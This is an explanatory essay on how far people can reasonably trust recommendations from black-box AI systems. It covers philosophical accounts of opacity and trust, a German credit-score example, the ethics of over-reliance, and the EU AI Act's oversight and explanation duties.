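# How far to trust black-box AI recommendations and predictions

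## Black-box advice and the question of how far to trust it

A black-box AI system is one whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not how it gets from one to the other. Doctors, bank employees and ordinary people now act on recommendations and predictions from such systems every day, usually with no way to check how they were produced. The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, calls it an open question how far anyone can trust a system without understanding how it reaches its conclusions. He thinks the question becomes more urgent as people hand over decisions about security, health care and safety to AI.

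### The advice situation

An AI system gives a person facing a decision some advice, which may be a recommendation, a prediction or an answer. The person accepts, changes or rejects the advice, and the result affects somebody.

A radiologist might think a shadow on a breast scan is harmless, while software trained on past scans gives an 80 percent probability that it is malignant. She can order a biopsy, ask for a second scan as a compromise, or keep to her own reading. She can see the scan and the probability, but not how the software got from one to the other. She may know how often the software was right on earlier scans, and perhaps which hospitals those scans came from. The patient may not know any of this, or even that software was used.

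A man asks a chatbot whether he can safely combine a painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text, and within seconds it gives a well-organized answer with reasons. The man is both the user and the person at risk. He doesn't know how often the chatbot answers questions like his correctly, even if someone has measured this. He isn't a pharmacist, so he has less knowledge to check the answer against than the radiologist had, but he can still read the leaflet in the box.

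People given black-box advice can follow advice they should have rejected (over-reliance) or reject advice they should have followed (under-reliance). Always following the advice prevents only under-reliance, and always ignoring it prevents only over-reliance. To avoid both, people have to be more willing to follow advice that is more likely to be right.

Reliance is acting on a system's advice, which others can observe. Trust is the attitude of counting on a system when one could be harmed if it fails, and philosophers dispute what this adds to reliance. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, or of the people behind it, that make trust in it well placed. The three can easily occur separately. A radiologist whose hospital requires her to follow the software relies on it even if she thinks it gives bad advice, and her patient may trust it even though it is not trustworthy.

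### What opacity is

The most influential definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) answered two critics who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He argued that scientists now depend on methods whose steps they cannot examine, and so face the new predicament of having to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He defined this predicament in two ways.

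- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t exactly when there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when X, being the kind of creature X is, cannot know all of those elements.

Ordinary opacity depends on what X happens to know, so learning can remove it, as when a student learns to read a flowchart. Essential opacity depends on what X is capable of knowing, so no amount of study removes it. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice reproduce such fast and complex computations. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) interprets this practical impossibility as a matter of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis could reduce what nobody can know.

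Taken literally, the definitions classify a process as either opaque or not, and not knowing one element of it is enough to make it opaque. By that standard, almost every machine is opaque to almost everyone, which doesn't help much in deciding what to trust. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that the definitions allow for degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque to the same person over time.

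The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" raises a harder problem, which Beisbart (2021) presents as a dilemma in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large chunks of a simulation, such as the state of the model at each moment, they are plainly relevant, but they are few and scientists do look at them, so the simulation is not opaque after all. If the elements are single additions of numbers, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. Beisbart also resists the reply that relevance depends on what the person wants to find out, since a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. He drops the elements from his own definition and counts a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

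Zednik keeps the elements and counts one as relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output or some other part of the process. Different people therefore need different elements. An engineer may need the value of a particular parameter, while a bank teller needs to know what goes in the box marked "income". This weakens Beisbart's worry if a person's role determines what they need to know, because a loan officer who loses interest still has a duty to give reasons. For questions of trust, the two accounts can be used together, with Beisbart's describing the difficulty and Zednik's focusing on the person who has it and the job that person is trying to do.

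### Where opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where a person could look at the workings but lacks the skill to read them. The third arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court can order a company to disclose its formula, and a layperson can hire an expert, but neither step helps much when experts cannot follow the model either.

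Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines one at a time five properties that earlier writers had blamed for this opacity. A deep neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, joined by numbers called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Søgaard first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has *inference-opacity* if experts cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It has *training-opacity* if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced the parameters. He compares a doctor who justifies a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray with one who says that past patients with these symptoms had cancer.

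His test starts with a small model that everybody regards as transparent, such as a decision tree (a short chain of if-then rules) or a Naive Bayes classifier (which combines one simple probability for each feature of the input). He then adds the property suspected of causing opacity and asks whether the model has become opaque.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
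|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with continuous values instead of discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output that does not change in proportion to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal variables with no fixed meaning of their own | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order of the batches makes no difference |

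Everyday examples support the view that a model can be nonlinear or use internal variables and still be understandable. A decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, is nonlinear, and anyone can follow it. Simple tax systems are nonlinear and understandable too. Physics students learn to work with internal variables such as "mass", which is shorthand for volume times density.

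Søgaard argues that size can make even a simple model opaque. Suppose a Naive Bayes model sorts film reviews, and a fifty-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones. An expert can explain that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, the number of words that count grows until no one can hold them all in mind, even though the model treats each word separately. Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to resist calling such a simple model opaque. He answers that being able to inspect each parameter is not the same as understanding why they jointly produce the result.

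Training-opacity can arise in a network with only two parameters. Thousands or millions of examples have each adjusted those two numbers, and the final values may depend on the order of the examples, which often nobody has recorded. Inference-opacity does not depend on how the weights were produced. If someone happened to draw the same weights at random, with no training, the resulting network would be exactly as hard to interpret as the original.

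One objection is that deep networks have all these properties at once, so the opacity might come from the combination. Søgaard answers that some networks lack one or another of the five, and that he has found no example in the literature of a small model with inference-opacity. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient cause. His test also depends on agreement about which small models count as transparent, so the result is best taken as a well-supported conjecture. It still matters in practice. Some methods can prune 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000, far too many for anyone to take in.

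### Who is in the dark about a credit score

If opacity is always relative to a person, then whether a system is a black box depends on who that person is. Tomsett and colleagues (2018) made this point about machine learning in *Interpretable to Whom?* and sorted the people around a system by their roles. Zednik works through the roles using a system that estimates the risk of a loan. A learning algorithm finds correlations between past applicants' income, age and home address and whether they repaid. Given a new applicant's details, the system then estimates the risk to the bank.

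The developers chose the type of model, the learning method and the data. They can look up every parameter, but they did not choose the values, and if the model is large they cannot say why it rates one applicant above another. The bank that deploys the system may know less than the developers, particularly if it bought the product from a supplier that keeps its methods secret. A teller who types in the applicant's details needs to know only what kind of entry each field requires and which output to pass on. A colleague in the back office receives the risk estimate and decides on the loan. The applicant, who is the decision subject, may see only the decision. Regulators want to know other things, such as whether the system complies with discrimination law.

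So different aspects of the same system are opaque to different people, for different reasons. A measure that helps one of them can be useless to another. The engineers could use a tool that showed which groups of parameters respond to income, but the applicant would not know what to do with it.

A recent change in Germany allows a check against a real credit score. Most people in the country turn to the credit bureau SCHUFA when a landlord, bank or phone company wants evidence that they pay their bills. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, its previous score drew on 250 criteria, and critics had long called the method over-complicated and opaque. When SCHUFA launched an online simulator to explain that score, Basic Thinking (2022) pointed out that the formula stayed secret. In March 2026 SCHUFA replaced the old score with a new one,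 which it describes as a sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. It says consumers and companies now see the same number for the first time. At the launch, Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers can work out their own score. The company calls the new score completely transparent.

By the tests above, that claim is partly right. Much of the secrecy has gone, adding up points takes no technical training, and a model with twelve criteria is small. Yet the German consumer federation, vzbv (2026), has collected complaints from people who say that their rating slipped although their finances had not changed, in some cases from very good to acceptable. One of them told a consumer advice centre in Bavaria that the drop was neither transparent nor justified. These complaints don't show how common such cases are. But they do show that people who can add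 up the twelve numbers still want to know why the company attaches those points to those criteria, and why the same finances now earn a worse rating. In Zednik's terms, the company has disclosed one set of relevant elements, and some of the decision subjects needed another. The objection that the drop was not justified goes beyond transparency, since a person can follow every step of a calculation and still object to the result.

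### Published weights and fluent explanations

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Such a model is no longer secret, since outsiders can run it on inputs of their own choosing and measure what happens inside it, but it is still a black box because its weights are a list of numbers that people can't readily interpret. Søgaard notes that every calculation inside a network is explicit and could in theory be printed out, and that the only obstacle to reading the printout is its length. Large language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Reading ten billion of them aloud at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 317 years and still wouldn't explain why the model gives one answer rather than another.

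Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody reading it would recognise turbulence or temperature. The useful descriptions are at a higher level than the record of individual molecules. Zednik says much the same about neural networks, which often represent abstract features of their data in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters. He adds that developers, who normally have the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation. The weights also do not record the order in which the training data arrived, so publishing them does not remove training-opacity either.

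When a chatbot explains its answer, the explanation is another output of the same network, produced by the same kind of computation. It can still make the model seem transparent, because a clear paragraph headed "my reasoning" is easier to read than a list of weights. If the man with the blood-pressure tablets asks why the combination is risky, he can get a sensible-sounding reply about the kidneys, but he can see no more of how the model produced that reply than of how it produced the first answer. In Humphreys's terms, the reply is another product of the process, which may or may not include a true report of the process's relevant elements. Fluency alone doesn't show that a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer, and researchers have tested how faithfully it does.

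Even an honest short explanation would be incomplete. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a long novel, where a shorter summary leaves out more. A three-sentence explanation of billions of multiplications is at best a drastic summary, and somebody has to check it against the network's actual computation.

The chatbot's reasons can still be useful. The man can check the claim about kidneys against the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. If the claim holds up, he has better grounds for believing the answer, although he knows no more than before about how the network produced it. Much confusion about explainable AI comes from failing to distinguish support for a conclusion from insight into the system that produced it.

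### How much trust, and on what grounds

The alternative to a machine's advice is often a person's, and people are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, who by coincidence has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in another patient with bushy eyebrows, he suspects she based the diagnosis on them. He can't find out, and Mary may not know herself, because introspection is unreliable. Søgaard concludes that neural networks are in practice less opaque than people, because investigators can inspect every step of the computation. He seems to be right about access to the mechanism. He also allows that people may prefer a doctor for reasons other than transparency, such as her legal status or more robust performance.

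If patients can reasonably trust Mary without seeing how she reasons, we cannot conclude from opacity alone that trust in a machine is misplaced. Von Eschenbach nonetheless argues that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. In *‘Opacity’ and ‘Trust’*, Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues (2025) challenge the common belief that less opacity always leads to more trust, and describe a relationship that depends on context. The two positions are compatible because one concerns what trust requires and the other what raises or lowers it, and people may feel more or less trust than is justified.

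The radiologist therefore has to decide how much weight the software's 80 percent figure deserves on this scan, which may differ from the weight it deserved on the scans in the software's record. She also has to decide whether a good record is reason enough to trust the figure, or whether she should want an explanation of how the software reached it as well. Her recent experience with the software may also distort her judgment. If it missed an obvious tumour last week, she may trust it far less than its record supports, and after a long run of correct answers she may trust it too much.

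## Why the degree of trust is an ethical matter

In 2016 Guruduth Banavar published *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a paper for IBM, where he was chief science officer for "cognitive computing", the company's name for AI that supports human decisions. He wrote that people would have to trust AI before society could benefit from it, and that AI would earn "the right level of trust" through repeated experience. He thought we trust things that behave as we expect them to, which is how we learn to trust that a cash machine will register a deposit or that a car will stop when we brake.

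Predictable behaviour isn't enough for trust, because people can come to expect bad behaviour. If a car's brakes failed whenever it rained, its owner would soon know what to expect and still wouldn't trust the car. Banavar's phrase doesn't distinguish between two kinds of expectation. A predictive expectation is a belief about what a system will do, such as how often it will be right. A normative expectation is a demand that someone do something, and they deserve blame if they don't. Banavar seems to see that prediction isn't enough, since he also asks companies for accountability, testing before release, and algorithms whose output people can understand.

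In her 2019 KMWorld column *Ethical issues in AI and cognitive computing*, Sue Feldman, a consultant on search software, called the question of how much to trust black-box recommendations and predictions central to AI ethics "because it raises the question of expectations". After years of watching the software industry and its customers, she was convinced that they disagree about how close to perfect software will be, or needs to be.

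Suppose a company sells software that reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly, and considers this a success. A hospital that expects near perfection may follow all of its advice, including the five wrong readings, and then stop using it after discovering a mistake. The hospital's mistaken expectation leads first to over-reliance and then to under-reliance. DBTA's *Ethical Considerations of AI Technologies*, a report of a 2019 conference panel that included Feldman, records both tendencies, though as impressions from a discussion and not measurements. The panel heard that people increasingly trust machines more than other people, but consider a machine unreliable unless it is 99.999% accurate, which allows one mistake in 100,000.

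Both writers had business interests in the subject. IBM sold AI systems, and Feldman ran Synthexis, which advised sellers and buyers of such software, according to Online Searcher's *AI and Ethics* (2020), a longer version of her column. Their reasons are partly commercial. Feldman wants the two sides to agree on an approach to avoid frustration and lawsuits, and Banavar ends by saying that stifling AI is a far greater risk than developing it. Their interests don't make them wrong, but people with nothing to sell need a different kind of reason to care how far AI is trusted.

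### An argument from risk to others

Such a reason can start from facts that both of them mention and add a moral premise.

1. People act on AI advice whose grounds they cannot check.
2. Relying on it too much and relying on it too little both cause harm, often to decision subjects who chose neither.
3. Developers, sellers and deployers influence how far people rely on it.
4. Those who shape a risk that others bear owe those others care.

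If all this is true, how far people are led to trust AI advice is a moral matter as well as a commercial or psychological one.

People can often check advice in part, as the man with the blood-pressure tablets can with his leaflet, but checking all of it independently every time would remove most of the reason for asking. Feldman points out in her KMWorld column that a retailer's stock often influences a product search more than the customer's needs do, and a customer who sees only the results can't easily notice this. The safest version of the premise is therefore that people act on advice they cannot fully check at the time.

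Relying on a system too much or too little can harm patients. A radiologist can miss a cancer by following a false all-clear or by dismissing a correct warning. In the second case, the patient is no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software. But a doctor owes her patients the use of good evidence within her reach, so missing a tumour she could have caught still counts as harm. Mistakes in how much to trust the system needn't be equally bad. An unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer do very different amounts of harm, and the patient bears most of it in both cases.

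Companies and institutions influence how much users rely on AI through ordinary decisions. A seller chooses which accuracy figures to advertise. A designer decides whether the screen shows 80 percent or just the word "malignant". A hospital can require its doctors to follow the software, or give them so little time per scan that they can hardly do anything else. The premise is only that developers affect reliance in ways they can foresee, so it holds even if users' own habits also play a part and a developer isn't at fault for users' gullibility. Developers who know that users tend to defer to machines can foresee more of their effect on reliance.

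The ethical argument depends mostly on the claim that people who shape a risk owe care to those who bear it. This claim is much more plausible when the possible harm is serious and foreseeable, and the person can reduce it with reasonable effort or expense. Without those limits it would be too strong, since anyone who recommends a restaurant shapes a small risk. Users can accept some risks by choosing to use a system, but only if they know roughly how large the risks are, and they often depend on the company to tell them. Patients and loan applicants may not have accepted any risk. Care requires companies not to overstate a system's record and to let users reject its advice easily, but it doesn't require the advice to be perfect.

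Philosophers dispute whether anyone can, strictly speaking, trust a machine, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because reliance is enough to cause the harm. Feldman's claim that the question of how far to trust AI is *central* to AI ethics is reasonable for AI that gives advice, because the advice does most of its good or harm when somebody acts on it. The argument doesn't quite prove her claim for AI ethics as a whole, since a company can invade people's privacy or eliminate their jobs with a system whose advice nobody follows.

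### Whether accuracy is all that matters

A critic might say that how far to trust a system is only a question of accuracy. On this view, people can trust the system more as engineers make it more accurate, and there is no separate ethical question.

The number of mistakes people make with AI depends on how they rely on it as well as how accurate it is. Suppose software gets 90 of 100 scans right. A radiologist who always follows it makes ten mistakes. If she catches six of its errors and never overrules it when it is right, she makes four. If she catches the same six but also overrules it on ten scans where it was right, she makes fourteen, which is worse than always following it.

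The critic can reply that the combined accuracy of the radiologist and the software is then what matters. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that accuracy is not enough, because decision-makers in many contexts have a moral duty not to base decisions on the output of black-box systems. Other writers had derived this duty from a duty to disclose how decisions are made. US law, for example, requires lenders who refuse credit to tell applicants which features of their application counted most. But employers have no such legal duty when they reject a job applicant, and disclosure doesn't make a bad procedure acceptable. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him about the coin.

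The judge fails to show what Grant and his co-authors call *due consideration*. A decision-maker shows a person due consideration if and only if she adopts procedures that respond appropriately to that person's moral claims on how she decides. Some of these claims depend on facts about the person, such as an innocent defendant's claim to be released. Others restrict the procedure regardless of those facts, so a prosecutor who uses an illegal wiretap treats even a guilty defendant unfairly.

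Within this framework, the critic's best case is what Grant and his co-authors call the argument from accuracy. Harmless defendants have a claim not to be locked up before trial, and courts will respect that claim most often if they use the most accurate method, so they should use a black-box system if it is the most accurate. Grant and his co-authors accept part of this argument. In their invented case, a court can choose between COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and TEALEAVES, which produces random scores. They assume that COMPAS is highly accurate. The court knowingly uses TEALEAVES, and it detains Sacco and releases Vanzetti, although the two men are equally harmless. Sacco can complain both that he was detained and that he was treated worse than Vanzetti, and the court has wronged him by choosing a method that it knew to be useless.

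Their objections to the rest of the argument rely on several cases.

- Black-box systems may do much worse in use than in testing, because they can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. One tool for screening CVs learned that applicants called Jared were likely to do well, presumably because the company that supplied the data once had a star employee of that name. Users who can't see the system's rules are less likely to notice.
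- A defendant with a long criminal record gets a high risk score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. The program was not designed to use such testimony, and it would be unfair for the judge to ignore it.
- An employer must set aside an applicant's race even if past discrimination has made race a statistical predictor of job performance. A system can learn such a pattern from other data without anyone noticing. Amazon abandoned a recruitment system after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

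Of these cases, only the duty to set evidence aside clearly conflicts with accuracy. Leaving out a real predictor can make predictions worse, and the employer must still do it, so decision-makers owe people something besides accurate predictions. The critic can accept the other cases. The CV tool shows that people should care about accuracy in use, and in the brain-tumour case, a judge who listens to the neurologist will predict better than one who doesn't.

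It also limits how far a decision-maker may rely on a system, however good its record. A judge who adopts every risk score without asking what the program left out fails in her duty to defendants, even when the scores are right. Grant and colleagues add that finding the facts is only half of the task. An employer who has promised someone a new post must weigh that promise, which is not a matter of prediction. They argue that in some cases the decision about how to treat a person must stay with someone capable of moral reasoning.

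It is less clear what people subject to automated decisions can usefully demand. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. She considers judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can show that a court detains too many harmless people, or detains one group more than another. They are less helpful to the man with the brain tumour, who needs someone to look at his own case before he goes to jail.

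### Whether talk of trust serves adoption

Others object that the focus should be on fairness, power and accountability rather than trust, and that companies talk about trust because they want customers.

In *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rossi, writing as IBM's head of AI ethics, lists "trust is key to adoption" among the company's principles. She warns that many people will not trust AI enough to adopt it fully unless companies deal with worries about bias, opacity and responsibility. She cites an IBM survey in which 82% of businesses were considering AI or moving ahead with it, and 60% of those feared liability. In this account, distrust appears mainly as an obstacle to sales. Mitja Kara, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, complains that people now ask how to make users want to trust a system instead of whether anyone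 should. He thinks the neglected questions include who profits from the system and whose interests it serves.

This is a good objection to treating more trust as the goal, but not to the argument from risk, which sometimes supports less trust. A hospital that discovers its software does badly on images from a new scanner ought to tell its radiologists, who will then trust it less on those images. A company that only ever tries to increase trust is probably aiming for adoption. Banavar's phrase "the right level of trust" allows for less trust, although his paper is mostly about how AI can earn more.

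The claim that fairness and power matter more than the degree of trust is partly right. A loan officer might know how often a system is wrong, and also that its mistakes fall mostly on one group of applicants. Her trust would then match the system's reliability, but the bank would still be treating those applicants unjustly. They can't fix this by trusting the system less, because they don't decide whether the bank uses it. Even when a system is fair, though, treating people well requires the right degree of trust, because staff can follow the system in cases it wasn't built for.

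### Who answers for the harm

When a radiologist follows bad advice from AI software and a patient suffers, the radiologist, the hospital and the software company can each blame another. The radiologist trusted an approved tool. The hospital relied on the company's figures when buying it. The company says that its product only advises and that a doctor decides. The panel in the DBTA report thought that blame would be hard to assign for self-driving vehicles, because the causes of a decision lie deep in the training data and algorithms.

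That difficulty concerns the cause of the error inside the system, but much of the responsibility depends on facts outside it that people can find out. If the radiologist had time to look at the scan, the skill to see the problem and the authority to overrule the software, she bears much of the responsibility. If the hospital told her to follow the software or gave her only a few seconds per scan, the hospital bears much of it. If the company advertised results from scans that were easier than the hospital's, the company bears some of it. These responsibilities can overlap, and the person who signed off on the decision may have had little control over it.

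How institutions assign blame also affects how much people rely on AI. If a hospital punishes doctors who overrule correct advice but excuses those who follow incorrect advice, cautious doctors will learn to protect themselves by following the advice, while patients bear the risk that it is wrong.

Banavar writes that trust is built upon accountability, but he mainly discusses how algorithms can explain their recommendations. An explanation may help an investigator find out what went wrong, but some person or organisation still has to answer for the harm, for example by apologising or paying compensation.

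### Whether AI may face a higher standard than people

People are opaque too, as in Søgaard's example of the doctor Mary, so objecting to opaque machines may seem unfair. Grant and his co-authors call this the double standard problem. They concede much of it, because human decision-makers also use evidence they ought to ignore, which is a moral reason against relying on human judgment too.

They answer that courts and banks can often use a simple statistical model instead, one whose rules people can read. Such models often predict better than human experts and about as well as black-box systems, and their faults are easier to find. They add that people may have at least a little insight into the evidence they are using, which would give human judgment some advantage over a black box, but they leave open how strong that advantage is.

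Replacing an opaque model with a short list of readable rules works well for loans and bail, where a few facts about a person provide much of the information. It helps less with a chatbot, because no such list can cover whatever questions people type. An opaque chatbot should instead be compared with the other help the person could realistically get.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) defends the double standard directly, arguing that two kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason often given for treating them differently is that a single program can do the work of thousands of decision-makers and repeat the same mistake everywhere.

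A higher standard of *accuracy* is much harder to defend as a condition for using a system at all. Suppose a radiologist misreads ten scans in 100 and a program misreads five. If a hospital waits for a program that misreads only one in 100,000, its patients will continue to have ten scans in 100 misread. The hospital would do better to compare the program with the care patients now receive, and to demand more of the company in other respects, such as honest figures and quick correction of faults that affect many hospitals at once.

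### The duties in EU law

The European Union has turned parts of this into law. Its AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring and credit scoring, among other purposes (Annex III), and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I).

Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, such systems must allow people to oversee them effectively. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Article 14 does not mention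 a tendency to rely too little. The law thus treats over-reliance as a foreseeable risk that companies must help to control, much in line with the argument from risk.

Legal scholars argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. For example, a provider can warn radiologists about over-reliance but doesn't set their working hours, which can contribute to it.

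None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to *ensure* that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

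Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by a decision can themselves have a right to an explanation. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even if a human made the final decision. It therefore covers a loan refusal by a bank employee who has read an AI system's risk estimate.

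The date this right starts to apply is less certain. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, notes that the July changes move only the dates they address, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so Article 86 seems to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether an applicant could successfully use the right before then.

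Once all the application dates have passed, a loan applicant should benefit from both Article 14 and Article 86. A patient whose radiologist uses high-risk software in a medical device should benefit from Article 14 but not from Article 86, which doesn't cover Annex I systems. A man at home who asks a general-purpose chatbot about his medication will probably benefit from neither.

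## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

If the man with the blood-pressure tablets follows bad advice from the chatbot and falls ill, he will probably say that he trusted it. Many philosophers would say he only relied on it, because a chatbot is not the kind of thing that anyone can trust. If they are right, the phrase "trustworthy AI", on which the European Union has built much of its AI policy, rests on a confusion between trust and reliance. Other philosophers think he may literally have trusted the chatbot.

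### Reliance and the extra factor

Both sides mostly agree about reliance. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. Sailors rely on the tide and commuters on the bus. Reliance doesn't require belief, since a climber whose only rope is worn can rely on it while doubting that it will hold.

Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else. Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this the "extra factor" in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. An old example shows why reliance alone does not seem to be enough. The people of Königsberg are supposed to have relied on the philosopher Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day. If he had stayed in bed one day, they would have been surprised but could not have complained, because he had promised them nothing. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*,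 describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. His clients can rely on him to get their taxes right, but they would be foolish to trust him.

The earlier distinction between predictive and normative expectations explains both cases. We only predict that a bridge will hold, so if it collapses, we can be angry with the engineers but not with the bridge. A friend who breaks a promise owes us an apology, because we demanded that she keep it as well as predicting that she would. On most accounts, trust involves both kinds of expectation, though either can occur without the other. Kant's neighbours predicted his walk without demanding it, while someone with a forgetful friend may demand that she keep her promise but predict that she won't.

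### Goodwill, betrayal and commitment

Philosophers disagree about what grounds the normative part. Annette Baier, whose 1986 article started much of the modern debate, thought that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill. On this view, I trust a friend with a secret only if I think she will keep it because she cares about me, and I am relying on her without trusting her if I think she will keep it to stay out of trouble.

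Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Holton proposed that trusting people means being ready to feel betrayed by them. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Alberto Giubilini retells one of Holton's examples. A climber near the top of a rock can grab a rope or take a companion's hand. Even if he thinks they are equally reliable, he has an extra reason to take the hand, and he will feel let down if his companion makes no effort to lift him, but not if the rope fails. Giubilini adds that the climber could calculate whether the rope will hold, and perhaps whether his companion is strong enough, but not whether the companion will be willing to try.

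"Betrayal" is too strong a word for many failures of trust. Viehoff (2023) notes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that he is slightly annoyed, but hardly betrayed, when a student he trusted to come to an online office hour doesn't show up. Katherine Hawley's account avoids this problem by defining trust in terms of commitments. I trust someone to do something if I believe she has a commitment to do it and rely on her to meet it. I distrust her if I believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. If she has no such commitment, neither attitude fits, which is why I neither trust nor distrust my doctor to repair my car. Philip Nickel's earlier account is similar but uses obligations instead of commitments.

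Hawley's and Nickel's accounts seem to work best for advice from strangers. A patient usually does not know whether the radiologist who reads her scan feels any goodwill towards her, but she knows that radiologists commit to reading scans carefully.

Some social scientists and philosophers give rational-choice accounts of trust that leave out its normative part. On these accounts, trusting someone means estimating how likely she is to do what you need and acting on that estimate. Trust in machines easily fits this definition. Critics reply that it describes only reliance and doesn't explain why people feel wronged when others break their trust.

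### The category-mistake argument

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which later inspired the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes the guidelines, which start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (openness about what a system does and, as far as possible, why). The group turned these into seven requirements covering human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability.

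The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, publicly called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because, he said, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti et al. explain the reasoning behind such objections.

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards those who trust it, or keeps its moral obligations to them.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
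3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this argument, calling an AI system trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category mistake. A swindler is untrustworthy because he is the kind of being that could have been honest, and an AI system is not that kind of being. Giubilini accepts that, if this is right, we can't distrust AI either.

In 2020, Mark Ryan used a version of the argument to criticize the EU guidelines. According to Durán and Pozzi, he considers three accounts of trust. On the affective account, the trustee must be moved by the trust placed in her, and AI has no feelings. On the normative account, others must be able to blame the trustee, and nobody can sensibly blame a program. AI does satisfy the rational-choice account, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. Anyone who speaks of trust in AI must therefore either treat machines as human or give up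 the distinction between trust and reliance. He recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping the phrase.

Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI obscures the responsibility of the companies that make it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, similarly warns that malicious developers will try to escape liability by blaming their software's supposed autonomy. This concern would be a reason to avoid the word "trust" even if the word made sense for AI, but it depends on how people respond to such language.

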